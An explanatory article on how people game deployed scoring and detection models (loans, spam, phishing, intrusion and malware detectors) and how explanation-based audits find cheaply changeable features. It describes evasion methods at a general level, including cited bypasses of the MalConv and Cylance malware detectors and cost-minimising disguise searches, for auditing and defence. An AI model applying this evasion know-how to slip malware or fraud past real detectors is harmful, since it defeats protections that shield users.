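# Gameable features in deployed models: how people change decisions by changing inputs, and how explanation helps to find the weakness

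## How people change a model's decision by changing its inputs

Banks, employers and public agencies use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or a visit from an inspector. The model turns facts about a person into a score, and the organisation acts on the score. The person often supplies those facts or can alter them. Somebody who knows or guesses what raises the score can therefore change an input and get a better decision without becoming a better borrower or employee. This is usually called gaming.

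In a loan application, the lender is the *decider*, the organisation that runs the model and acts on its output, and the applicant is the *decision subject*. Each input the model uses, such as stated income, is a *feature*. The *decision rule* is the model together with the threshold that turns its score into a yes or a no.

The lender wants to know whether the applicant will repay, but nobody can observe that on the day of the application, so the lender relies on features that tend to go with repayment. Some of these are *proxies*, which predict the quality of interest without causing it. One example is the amount of savings an applicant reports on the form. Among honest applicants, a high reported amount goes with repayment, but reporting a higher amount does not increase the applicant's savings.

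Cofone and Strandburg, in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, call a decision procedure gameable only if people can raise their chances of a good outcome without changing their underlying qualifications. Doing so is *gaming*, while *improvement* means changing a feature by changing the underlying quality. The same feature can allow both. For example, an applicant can report a higher salary by taking a better-paid job, which is improvement, or by overstating the old salary, which is gaming. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) makes the distinction precise by separately representing the applicant's initial features, the features the decider sees after the change, and the applicant's true features after the change. Improvement changes the true features to match what the decider sees, whereas gaming leaves them at their initial values and changes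 only the observed features, which are all the decision rule can use.

A lender has no reason to discourage every effort to raise a score. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) warns against treating all such effort as gaming, since an assessment can also motivate people to get better at the thing assessed. Gaming is not always harmful, either. A sound borrower whom the model has wrongly marked down may get the decision he deserves by gaming it, and Cofone and Strandburg reserve the term "socially undesirable gaming" for behaviour that makes a proxy less informative.

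### When a feature is open to gaming

The person a decision is about can game a feature only if they control it, would benefit from a better decision, and would lose less by changing the feature than they would gain. Almeida, writing for engineers on the blog of the digital bank Nubank, gives control and incentive as the two conditions. The third condition comes from the economics of signalling, which Cofone and Strandburg apply to algorithms.

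People can change only some of the things that determine a model's decision. Cofone and Strandburg describe an imaginary parole model that predicts rearrest, because the authorities have no direct way to know who will commit a violent crime. A prisoner can't change that choice of stand-in, and he usually can't break into the database that holds his record. He can behave well in prison, if he knows that good behaviour counts and roughly how much. Nobody can change their age, and moving house to get a better postal code is expensive. Applicants have the most control over self-reported figures, because they produce the data as well as the behaviour behind it.

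The *cost of change* covers money, effort, risk and whatever the person gives up by making the change. A spammer who rewrites an advertisement until it passes the filter gains nothing if the advertisement no longer sells. A *gameable feature* is one that has a low cost of change, affects the decision, and can be changed without changing the quality being judged.

### A worked example

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules on the assumption that people change their features in response to them. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives a simple loan example. A lender scores applicants on income, a credential and the assets they report, and each unit of any of these adds 1 point. One applicant is 1 point short of acceptance. Acceptance is worth 1 to him and rejection is worth 0, and the costs of changing his features are measured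 in the same units.

He can raise his income honestly at a cost of 0.8, or overstate it at a cost of 0.3. He can earn the credential at a cost of 0.6 but cannot forge it. He can overstate his assets at a cost of 0.2, and in this example he has no honest way to raise them.

| What the applicant does | Cost | Gain after cost | True qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstates assets | 0.2 | 0.8 | unchanged |
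| Overstates income | 0.3 | 0.7 | unchanged |
| Earns the credential | 0.6 | 0.4 | better |
| Raises income | 0.8 | 0.2 | better |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | unchanged |

So he overstates his assets. Earning the credential would also have left him better off, and he would have done it if the two ways of faking had not been available. The lender accepts an applicant who is no more likely to repay than before and loses the improvement that the same rule could have prompted. This calculation assumes that nobody checks the claims; Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's full model adds the chance of getting caught.

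In general, an applicant does best to change only the feature that takes the least effort per point. If changing a feature by one unit takes effort *c* and adds *w* points, each point takes effort *c*/*w*. An applicant who is *g* points short should therefore close the whole gap with the feature that has the lowest *c*/*w*, since points gained through any other feature would take more effort. The total effort is *g* × *c*/*w*, and he makes the change only if acceptance is worth more to him than that. This holds when the score is a weighted sum and effort is linear, meaning that the tenth unit takes as much effort as the first. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) reaches the same result.

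At 0.2 a point, overstating assets is worthwhile for anyone less than 5 points short of the threshold, while earning credentials, at 0.6 a point, is worthwhile only up to about 1.7 points. Gaming therefore attracts people who would not have reached the threshold through honest effort, and who may be much worse risks than the applicant in the example.

The other concerns the weights. If the lender halves the weight on reported assets, gaining a point through assets now costs 0.4, so the applicant overstates his income instead, at 0.3 per point, and the gaming moves to another feature without any of it stopping.

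In practice, the difficulty of changing a feature often doesn't rise in proportion to the size of the change. A slightly inflated salary is easier to defend than a tripled one. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that when each further unit of change is harder than the last, the applicant spreads his changes over several features until one more point is equally hard to gain through each of them. Yes-or-no features also break the simple rule, because a person can switch each of them only once and may need to switch many.

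The applicant's choice also depends on how likely he thinks a fake is to work. Suppose he puts that probability at *p*, perhaps because he is guessing at what the model uses. Overstating assets is then worth *p* − 0.2 to him, against a sure 0.4 from the credential, so he does better to earn the credential once *p* falls below 0.6. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) studies choices of this kind. In its model, some people take the easier, uncertain route even though improvement would make acceptance certain, and when improvement is hard enough, everyone who acts at all manipulates.

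Cofone and Strandburg add that a model combining many features in complicated ways is hard to game, because people would have to make coordinated changes to several features. This argument is reasonable for models in which no single feature has much weight, but it is weaker where changing one easily altered feature is enough to change the decision. Almeida expects attackers to find such features, and the particular values that move the score, by trial and error.

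### Why models learn to rely on gameable features

Such a feature comes in with the training data, and hardly any lender would choose it on purpose. The lender fits the model to past borrowers, and if those borrowers faced no such model, they had no reason to inflate their assets. Their asset figures were mostly accurate and predicted repayment well. Training puts weight on the figure because it predicted well, and the records don't show how easily a future applicant could change it.

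The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, writing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularity may be genuine rather than spurious. But it depends on the institutions in place when somebody collected the data, and a new decision rule changes those institutions.

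Gamba and Hennesy (2024), in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, model a lender who knows from clean data how the chance of repayment rises with some feature, and who announces that the same formula will set interest rates for the next borrowers. Those borrowers can inflate the feature at a cost. In the standard versions of the model (logit and probit), weak borrowers are more likely to do so because an extra point cuts the interest rate more for someone with a poor score than for someone with a good one. A given reported value then covers both borrowers who really have it and weaker ones who inflated theirs to reach it. When the lender refits the formula on the new data, its intercept, its slope or both are lower than before, unless the feature never predicted repayment.

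If every borrower inflates the feature by the same amount, the ranking of borrowers stays the same, and the lender can subtract the inflation and predict as well as if nobody had manipulated it. Predictions get worse when borrowers inflate the feature by different amounts, as when some game it and others don't.

These are theorems about a model of borrowers, not measurements of real ones, although Gamba and Hennessy cite two earlier studies that documented firms managing their reported earnings before issuing bonds. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), which Goodhart himself co-wrote, shows that a common family of machine-learning methods, regressions that shrink their coefficients to avoid overfitting, also goes wrong when the training data are clean but later applicants manipulate theirs.

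The first technical treatments came from spam filtering. The features there are words, the decision subject is the spammer (an *attacker*, in the language of security), and adding innocent words to a message doesn't make it any less spam. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled filtering as a game in which the attacker alters a message only if the alterations cost less than getting through is worth. On a collection with 481 spam messages, a standard filter missed 94, and it missed all 481 once the simulated attacker could add up to 20 words to each message. A filter designed for this attack missed only 93, though it was given the attacker's costs. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter, and let him learn about it by sending test messages. They inverted the ratio in the price-per-point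 rule for linear costs, so that the attacker changes the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. Against two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, an attacker with a dictionary of 23,000 words typically needed 23 word changes to beat one and 10 to beat the other, though finding them typically took well over 100,000 queries. Lowd and Meek's companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, reports that the filter beaten with 10 changes was the more accurate one on ordinary mail, so good performance on past data was no sign of resistance to attack. It also found that an attacker with no access to the filter could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 or fewer well-chosen words.

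### Gaming and other attacks on models

Almeida calls any malicious manipulation of feature values an "adversarial attack", but many researchers associate that term with adversarial examples. These are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice, such as a photograph with faint noise added, but enough to flip the model's output. Gaming is limited by how expensive or difficult a change is, rather than by its size, so the change may be large and obvious, like a doubled asset figure. The model need not malfunction either, since it gives the higher score that an honest applicant with the same figure would rightly get. The mathematics still overlaps, because both attackers look for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, though they measure the change differently.

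Poisoning happens earlier than gaming: the attacker plants or alters training data to change the decider's model, whereas a person who games takes the model as it is and changes only his own input. Gaming also changes the model when the decider retrains on the inputs it receives. Dalvi and colleagues simulated many rounds of this, and the two sides never settled on fixed strategies. Spammers added innocent words, the retrained filter learned to associate those words with spam, the spammers dropped them, and a later filter treated them as innocent again.

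Ordinary fraud overlaps most with gaming. An applicant who invents assets both commits fraud and games the model. Cofone and Strandburg, following a typology by the legal scholars Bambauer and Zarsky, count false reporting as one of four gaming strategies. But much gaming involves no false statement. Cofone and Strandburg describe an employee who hears that a promotion is coming, works hard just long enough to get it, and then slacks off. Much fraud also has nothing to do with a model's features, such as a forged signature on a contract that no software scores. Text hidden in a résumé for a language model to read may or may not be fraud, depending on whether what it claims is true.

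Someone who uses a model to make decisions and finds that it relies on a gameable feature can use other features instead, keep the rule secret, design the rule to account for how people will respond to it, or verify what people claim. The choice depends on whether explanations of a model reveal when it relies on a feature in a way that matters, whether disclosing a rule increases gaming, and whether gaming changes language models' decisions, all of which are disputed.

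## Finding reliance on gameable features through explanation

A lender has to find a gameable feature before it can address the problem, but the usual test of a model doesn't reveal such features. The test measures accuracy on past cases that the model has not seen. If past borrowers reported their assets honestly, a model that relies heavily on reported assets passes easily.

Phishing detectors, which pick out fake websites built to steal passwords, can be accurate and still easy to fool. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, trained four kinds of model on a standard collection of 11,055 websites. Accuracy on unseen sites ranged from 92.7% to 96.5%. The median effort needed to disguise a fake site that the model had caught was two units for all four models, where one unit is a change that takes a day at most,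 so by this measure the most accurate model was no harder to fool than the least accurate.

In this field, explanation means any method for working out which inputs a model's output depends on. An auditor can list those inputs and check which ones an outsider could alter. Attackers who can study the model can do the same, which is a good reason for the decider to do it first. But explanation methods work only from the model and its data, which don't record who can change a feature or how hard it is to change, so the auditor has to supply that information.

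Researchers have developed the steps of such an audit separately, mostly in computer security. In an audit that combines them, the auditor lists the features and who controls each, estimates how hard each is to change, and measures how much the model relies on it. She then searches for the easiest change that flips a decision, ranks the features by the results, and repeats the search after any fix.

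### Who controls each feature, and what a change costs

A network intrusion detector sorts traffic into attacks and ordinary use. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, studied detectors that use 82 measurements of each connection, and divided these features by whether an attacker can control them. Attackers control what their own machines send and when, but not how the victim's machine answers or how the network protocol frames the exchange. Zaro classed 42 features as controllable and 40 as not. Attackers only partly control some of the 42, because a figure such as the average packet size over a whole connection also depends on the victim's replies. Counting these as controllable overstates the attacker's power.

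In financial data, the number of features that people can change differs greatly from one model to the next. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) assumes that home-loan applicants could change 28 of the 33 features in one model, including the time of the loan appointment. For a set of about 600,000 financial transactions, it assumes that a fraudster could change only three: the type of payment card, the email domain and the type of device.

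Kireev and colleagues measure a change by how much money it costs rather than by its size. Switching from an Android phone to an iPhone can't be called a small or large change, but it costs the fraudster money. Raising a figure may also cost more than lowering it by the same amount, which a measure of size would miss. In their study of fake Twitter accounts, they assume that attackers buy older accounts, likes and retweets on darknet markets.

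As Kireev and colleagues point out, the auditor needs only a lower bound on the cost of changing a feature, because a model that withstands attackers who pay that amount also withstands attackers who have to pay more. Overestimating the cost is the dangerous mistake, since the model may then pass the audit and fail in use.

When changing a feature has no market price, its cost can be measured in time. Allagan and colleagues assign one unit of cost to a change that a phisher can make within a day, and four units to one that needs several weeks of outside activity, such as building up visitor traffic. They cite earlier research that put the median phishing campaign at under 21 hours, so phishers effectively have no time for changes that take weeks. A page's appearance and security certificate can be changed quickly, while changing the age of its web domain takes much longer.

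To check for gaming, the auditor should use the cost of faking a feature. For income in the earlier loan example, that is the 0.3 per point for overstating it, not the 0.8 for actually raising it.

### Measuring how far the model relies on a feature

Some designers delete suspect features in advance instead of measuring whether the model relies on them. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) describes several network-traffic models built this way. Some of their designers removed only addresses, while others also removed sequence numbers and timestamps. Measurement replaces such guesses with evidence of which features a model uses.

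*Permutation importance* measures how much a model's accuracy depends on one feature. The auditor takes past cases with known outcomes and shuffles that feature's values among them. For example, each applicant might get somebody else's reported assets while keeping everything else. She runs the model again and records the drop in accuracy. If the model gets 90% of cases right before the shuffle and 84% after it, the permutation importance of reported assets is 6 percentage points.

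A finding that a model relies on a gameable feature applies only to that model. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, observe that a feature may be important to one well-performing model and unimportant to another, and they propose reporting the range of its importance across all models that perform well. An audit therefore needs to measure reliance in the model that makes the decisions, and to repeat the measurement each time that model is retrained.

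*Shapley-value attribution* explains a single decision. Like other forms of *feature attribution*, it gives each feature a share of the credit for a model's output. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. The auditor compares a refused applicant with a reference, such as an accepted applicant. She starts with the reference's features, replaces them one at a time with the refused applicant's, and records how the score changes each time. The change can depend on which features she has already replaced, so a feature's Shapley value is the average change from replacing it, taken over all possible orders.

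In symbols, let *n* be the number of features, and let *v*(*S*) be the change in the score when the features in the set *S* take the applicant's values and the rest keep the reference's. The Shapley value of feature *j* is

φⱼ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *j*. The second bracket is what *j* adds once the features in *S* have changed. The first is the fraction of all orders in which exactly those features come before *j*. The values of all the features add up to the whole difference in score between the applicant and the reference.

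In an invented example, a lender scores applicants on income and assets and accepts anyone at 0.50 or above. The accepted reference applicant scores 0.70 and the refused applicant scores 0.30. Replacing the reference applicant's income with the refused applicant's lowers the score from 0.70 to 0.50, and then replacing the assets lowers it to 0.30. In the other order, replacing the assets lowers the score from 0.70 to 0.65, and then replacing the income lowers it to 0.30. Income therefore accounts for 0.20 in one order and 0.35 in the other, an average of 0.275. Assets account for 0.20 and 0.05, an average of 0.125. The two averages add up to the full 0.40 difference between the applicants' scores.

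*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses this method to find the main reason for refusing a credit applicant. It groups the features into six blocks, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations to run for each reference applicant, and calculates the values exactly. The number of combinations doubles with each added feature, so auditors of larger models use faster methods, usually from a family called SHAP. *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling* (2026) lists two other guarantees that make the method popular in credit scoring. A feature with no influence on the output gets a value of zero, and a feature's value does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

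### Why importance is not exploitability

The refused applicant in the example needs another 0.20 points. If he keeps his own income and reports the reference applicant's assets, his score rises to 0.50 and he gets the loan. The Shapley value of his assets is only 0.125 because it averages their effect over the orders in which the features can be changed, so it understates what he gains by changing his assets alone.

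The bigger gap between features' importance and their exploitability arises because features differ in how hard they are to change. In another invented model, the score is a weighted sum, and a feature's attribution is how much a person can raise their score by moving that feature across its whole range.

| Invented figures | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Cost of moving it across its range | 100 | 1 |
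| Score gained per unit of cost | 0.004 | 0.05 |

A's attribution is eight times B's, so an auditor who reads only the attribution row will worry about A. But B raises the score 12.5 times as much as A per unit of cost. An applicant who is 0.04 short of the threshold can close the gap by changing B at a cost of 0.8, while changing A would cost 10.

However, changing B gets him the decision only if B's range is large enough. An applicant who is 0.20 short can gain at most 0.05 from B, at a cost of 1, and must gain the other 0.15 from A, at a cost of 37.5. Most people in his position wouldn't bother. The danger from a feature that is easy to change but has a small attribution therefore depends on how many people are just below the threshold.

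Rare features cause a different problem, because both measures usually average over past cases. Suppose one file in 1,000 contains a certain word, and adding the word to any file makes the model accept it. Shuffling the word among the 1,000 files changes two of them at most, so its permutation importance is close to zero. The average Shapley value is small too, since most files and most references lack the word. An auditor could read both tables and miss a word that turns any rejection into an acceptance, so the audit can't stop at measuring reliance.

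### Searching for the cheapest change that flips a decision

A *counterfactual explanation* states which change to the inputs would have changed the decision. Lenders can give one to a refused applicant as advice. An auditor looks for the change that is easiest to make, whether or not anyone should make it.

Allagan and colleagues find the exact lowest-cost way to disguise a fake site so that the model accepts it. Each of the 30 features in their data can be suspicious, neutral or legitimate. Their program starts from a fake site that the model has caught and lists every version that is one change away, with its cost. It then repeatedly takes the lowest-cost version it has not yet examined, runs the model on it, and adds the versions that are one change further on. Because the program examines versions in order of cost, the first one the model accepts is the lowest-cost disguise. The search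 typically took 0.3 seconds per site.

Running the exact search on 300 sites gave the median cost of two units. It also showed that the weakness lay in three of the 30 features, which accounted for between 82% and 96% of all the changes in the cheapest disguises, depending on the model. An attacker using a simpler method and 50 test queries per site did nearly as well. At a budget of two units, the share of sites still caught was at most 8 percentage points higher than under the exact search.

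Allagan and colleagues conclude that the lowest-cost change limits how robust any model can be, whatever its type. Their theorem is weaker than this conclusion. It states that if a given share of sites can pass with one change of the lowest cost, then at least that share can pass at that cost, which is nearly true by definition. The evidence is that four quite different models all had a median cost of two, but the data set is dated and the costs are estimates. When Allagan and colleagues doubled the cost of the low-cost changes, the median doubled to four, but the same three features still ranked highest. The ranking of features is therefore more trustworthy than the cost figure.

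An exact search becomes impractical when features take many values. Kireev and colleagues use a greedy search, which at each step makes the change with the largest gain in score per unit of cost. This is the price-per-point rule from the loan example, recalculated after every step because the model may not be a weighted sum. On the transaction data, keeping 10 or 100 candidate files at each step raised the success rate by less than a percentage point over keeping one. For features such as income, the search tries only values on a grid, so a coarse grid can miss a value between two points that would flip the decision at low cost.

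A greedy search may miss changes that would get an attack past the detector. Zaro therefore used a solver that can prove that no combination of permitted changes would work for a particular attack. The solver takes far more computing, so Zaro ran it on only a sample of the attacks and only for models built from decision trees.

### Ranking the features and testing again

The auditor ranks the features by counting how many unfavourable decisions flip when she changes each feature alone, then dividing by the cost of the change. Suppose the invented model above refused 1,000 applicants, of whom 120 are within 0.05 of the threshold and 800 are within 0.40. Moving B across its range flips 120 decisions at a cost of 1, and moving A flips 800 at a cost of 100. B therefore ranks first, with 120 flips per unit of cost compared with 8 for A. This ranking misses features that flip a decision only in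 combination, so she has to find those in the complete disguises from the search.

The decider then changes the model, the rule or the way it collects the data, and the auditor runs the search again on the result. Skipping this second search is risky because applicants and attackers move to the next feature that is easiest to change. Allagan and colleagues tested a reduced phishing detector with eight features, chosen to favour those that are hard to change, such as domain age, but kept one easy feature, the state of the security certificate. The median effort needed to disguise a site stayed at two units, and in at least 97% of cases the easiest disguise began with the certificate. The results improved only when they also assumed that attackers could not make the hard-to-change features look fully legitimate. Under that assumption, 17% to 19% of the sites became impossible to disguise within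 the effort limit, but only for three of the four models.

Deleting a feature may also leave its information in the data. Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, examined a collection of traffic from internet-connected devices in which one machine had sent 99.5% of the attack traffic in six of the seven attack categories. A model could score well by learning that machine's address. Yet when they removed all the address features, one leading model's score on a combined measure of errors on attacks and ordinary traffic barely changed, from 88.36% to 88.07%. Either the model had never needed the addresses or it got the same information from other fields, and removing the addresses alone can't show which. The score rose to 92.58% once they also removed port numbers and protocol fields, though results varied by 6 to 8 points across the three runs, so the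 rise is uncertain. With those fields removed, the detection rate for one kind of attack, in which an infected device quietly contacts its controller, fell from 27.78% to zero.

Removing only some of the suspect features can make a model worse. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) examines a counter in network packets that the sender's operating system sets to a fixed starting value. An attack detector can use this counter to recognise the machine without learning anything about attacks. The study used an importance ranking and tiny models, each trained on a single feature, to find the problem, and then removed suspect features in stages. It warns that removing some of them can disturb a useful signal and still leave enough of the misleading one to do harm on new data. In *Explainability-Guided Defense*, Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026) repeat the process during training.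 Their program explains the model, suppresses the suspect features, retrains and explains again. So far they have tried it only on image classifiers, a setting without applicants or a list of prices for changing features.

### Two malware detectors in 2019

In two cases from 2019, outsiders did this analysis before the decider did. Both systems are old now, and the cases matter as history. In *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019) studied MalConv, a neural network that reads a Windows program as a raw string of bytes and estimates whether it is malicious. They used integrated gradients, an attribution method that moves in small steps from a neutral baseline, here an empty file, to the real file and adds up how strongly the output responds to each byte along the way. As with Shapley values, the bytes' shares add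 up to the difference between the output for the real file and the output for the empty one.

The network relied heavily on the file's headers, the blocks at the start that Windows uses to load the program. Demetrio and colleagues claim in their abstract that it learned nothing meaningful from the sections that hold the program's code and data. Their results support a weaker claim, since the code section also had a large influence. More surprisingly, the network gave weight to the DOS header, a leftover from an older operating system. Modern Windows reads only two values in it, and the rest has no bearing on whether a program is harmful.

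This mattered because disguised malware still has to work. Changing its code can easily break it, but changing the unused bytes of the DOS header does not. Demetrio and colleagues altered only those bytes in 60 malicious files, and the network then classified 52 of them as benign. The largest attributions belonged to other headers, which Windows does use, so the attack relied on bytes that were safe to change rather than on the part of the file that mattered most to the network.

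Sixty files is a small sample, and the attack used full access to a reduced version of the network. Demetrio and colleagues also did not attack low-attribution parts of the files for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show that the attribution located the weakness. They add that a human analyst would not be fooled, because the altered header is easy to replace with a normal one.

In July of the same year, a commercial product turned out to have a similar weakness. Cylance, a company that BlackBerry had recently bought, sold antivirus software that used a neural network to score program files. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how researchers at the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber analysed the features the product used. Many were hard to change because each malicious program would need separate work, but features based on text inside the file were easy to change. The researchers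 found that the product relied heavily on such text and was biased towards one popular video game, so adding text from the game made malicious files look benign.

Reports differ on how often the bypass worked. Tom's Hardware's *BlackBerry's Cylance AI Antivirus Defeated by Embarrassing Universal Bypass* reports that it succeeded with all of the ten leading malware samples for May 2019 and with 90% of a larger sample of 384. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* gives over 83% for the same 384 files. The CERT Coordination Center's warning about the flaw, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), puts the reported rate at about 85%, adds that Cylance's own tests gave 50%, and concludes that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

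Cylance replied that the technique could get past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances, but was not a universal bypass. It issued a patch on 21 July, three days after Skylight Cyber published. The patch added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. Cylance said it had fully fixed the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the particular text the researchers had used from working, but thought attackers could almost certainly still evade the model by manipulating the remaining features. It based that judgement on neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence either way for program files. In September, Skylight Cyber reported that the technique still worked on the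 home edition and that it could not check the fix in the business edition.

Cylance might not have spotted the weakness in an ordinary importance table. Text from one game is probably rare in a large collection of files, and its average importance over that collection would then be low. Looking at how easily an attacker could change each feature would have pointed to text straight away.

### Audits in 2026

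Recent audits of fraud and intrusion models mostly carry out only some of these steps. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) examines a fraud model with 79 inputs by averaging each feature's absolute Shapley values over 2,000 transactions. The number of different senders who had paid into the receiving account ranked ninth, with an average of 0.40. None of the 64 inputs that summarised an account's position in the payment network averaged more than 0.013, and three other features had no influence. This ranking helps auditors decide which inputs to keep, but to check for gaming they would still have to ask how easily a fraudster could change the number of senders, perhaps by opening more accounts.

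In *Understanding AI Methods for Intrusion Detection and Cryptographic Leakage*, Zilouchian, Chavez and Koch (2026) ranked the inputs of an intrusion detector by permutation importance, then moved the top ones in each attack record into the range typical of ordinary traffic. Before the change, the detector caught about 99% of attacks and scored 0.998 on a summary measure where 1 is perfect. Changing the top five features cut the score to 0.615, and changing the top ten cut it to 0.579. With ten changed, the detector caught only 34% of attacks and missed more than 41,000.

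These figures measure how much the detector depends on a few inputs, and they probably overstate what an attacker could do. Zilouchian and colleagues did not consider who controls the features. One feature they single out is the amount of data the destination machine sends, which an attacker can influence only indirectly. Their data set, NSL-KDD, is also old. On the other hand, they did not look for the most damaging changes. Altering 20 features hurt the detector less than altering ten, so a real attacker would have altered only the ten.

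Zaro got very different results when only the 42 features open to the attacker could change. Two tree-based models still caught 99.7% of attacks when the changes at most roughly doubled a typical feature, and Zaro confirmed with the exact solver that almost no attacks got through. Under larger changes, one neural network caught as few as 18.7%, so the type of model mattered here, unlike for phishing. The data, models and permitted changes all differ from those of Zilouchian and colleagues, so the attacker's limited control over the features can't explain the whole difference between 34% and 99.7%. Zaro suggests that the tree models held up because many of their decisions depend on features the attacker can't change, such as the victim's replies, but has not verified this. Measuring the permutation importance of those 40 features would test it directly.

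## Relying on features that are costly to change or that cause the outcome

Once an audit shows that a model relies on reported assets, the lender can replace them with other features. Researchers have proposed two ways to choose these. Security engineers prefer features that are hard to change, and they spread the model's weight over many of them so that changing any one has little effect on the prediction. Economists and specialists in causal inference prefer features that cause the outcome, because an applicant who actually raises such a feature also becomes more likely to repay.

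### Why even weights make gaming harder

Much of the evidence on even weights comes from Drebin, a program from 2014 that detects malicious Android apps. It describes an app by yes-or-no features, such as whether the app asks for permission to send text messages or contains a certain web address. Each feature has a weight, and Drebin flags the app if the sum of the weights of the features present reaches a threshold. Attackers can usually add features safely, because an unused permission or code that never runs doesn't affect how the app works. Removing features is riskier, since the app may need them.

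Suppose ten features count as signs of a harmless app and together can lower the score by 10 points. A malicious app has none of them and is 5 points over the threshold. If one feature lowers the score by 5.5 points and the other nine by 0.5 each, the attacker needs to add only the first. If each lowers it by 1 point, the attacker needs to add six, because Drebin would still flag an app exactly on the threshold.

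Changing *K* yes-or-no features moves the score by at most the sum of the *K* largest weights, ignoring their signs. If the weights of *d* features add up to 1, a single change can move the score by up to 1 when one feature has all the weight, but by only 1/*d* when the weights are equal.

The argument holds only if each feature is binary and a person can change it only once. An applicant can keep raising a number such as reported assets, so if its weight is halved, he can report twice the increase for the same gain. Equal weights are also best only when all features are equally hard to change. An attacker looks for the most points for the least effort, so a feature that takes ten times the effort to change can safely have ten times the weight.

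Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, built a version of Drebin that caps the size of every weight during training. Their method allows a different cap for each group of features, depending on how easily attackers can change them, but their experiments used the same limits for all features. They trained both versions on 30,000 apps and set each threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless apps. Then they simulated an attacker who knew the model completely. Two changes per app reduced the original version's detection rate to 60%, while the same drop in the capped version took fifteen. They call this roughly a tenfold gain, though the increase from two to fifteen is 7.5-fold. Without an attack, the capped version caught slightly less malware than the original.

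They also tested a capped model without the features that attackers can alter most freely. It used only the app's manifest, the file that declares the app's permissions and components. Attackers can add entries to the manifest but can't remove existing ones without breaking the app. This model performed significantly worse than the others on ordinary malware, before any attack.

The apps in this experiment date from 2010 to 2012, and attackers have since found better methods. Pierazzi and colleagues (2020) transplanted working code from harmless apps into malicious ones, and tested this on both the original Drebin and the capped version. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that the attack produced an undetected version of every malicious app in all four set-ups tested. Spreading weight evenly across features therefore increases the number of changes an attacker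 needs, but doesn't make evasion impossible. Demontis and colleagues had anticipated this, because after enough changes their simulated malware had almost the same features as harmless apps, and no way of weighting those features could have told them apart.

### Even attributions as a sign of robustness

A cap on weights suits models that have one weight per feature. For other models, an auditor might look at feature attributions. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (Melis, Scalas and colleagues, 2020) tested whether malicious apps with evenly spread attributions are harder to disguise. One of its two measures of evenness adds up the absolute values of the attributions, then divides the sum by the largest absolute value and by the number of features counted. The result is 1 if all the attributions are equal in size and close to 0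 if one feature dominates.

One study compared evenness with resistance to attack for five classifiers and two collections of apps. For one malicious app, the capped model had an evenness of 0.53, and the attacker had to add 39 features to get past it. A model that could combine features in more complicated ways had an evenness of 0.26, and the attacker had to add 31 features.

The link was fairly strong on the apps from 2010 to 2012. The correlations for one evenness measure ranged from 0.47 to 0.80 with an attribution method that multiplies each feature's value by how strongly the output responds to it. The link was weaker for most models on the apps from 2014 to 2016. For a ridge regression, the correlation was only 0.18 on one measure and 0.10 on the other. Melis and colleagues describe all the results for the newer apps as significant at the 1% level, but their table doesn't support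 this for the ridge regression. A simpler attribution method, which leaves out the feature's value, gave no reliable information.

Evenness is at best an indirect sign of robustness here. The better attribution method assigns zero to every feature an app lacks, and those are the features the simulated attacker adds. The measure also ignores that some features are harder to change than others. The training program of Wang and colleagues ignores this too. It suppresses a feature if it gets a large attribution that a more trusted model doesn't support, if the output is too sensitive to it, or if its attribution is unstable.

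### Models that added content cannot fool

In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) doubt that a malware detector can rely on hard-to-change features at all. They call the strategy "moot" because attackers can alter almost any feature by padding the program with useless material. Instead, they rely on the fact that material is easy to add but hard to remove.

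A model is *monotonic* if its score never falls when a feature rises. Suppose a higher score means more suspicion, and every feature counts something that attackers can add but not remove. Adding material then can't lower the score, so a flagged program stays flagged however much the attacker adds. Even weights, by contrast, protect against only a limited number of changes.

A monotonic model needs suitable features. An attacker can lower the share of a file taken up by a certain character by adding other characters, but this doesn't lower the number of times the character occurs. Attackers can also swap one system function for another that does the same job, which lowers one count and raises another, but a single count covering both functions stays the same. Gimenez and colleagues prove that any detector with this kind of robustness is equivalent to a monotonic model on suitably reworked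 features, so a decider who wants the guarantee can't get it from a fundamentally different design.

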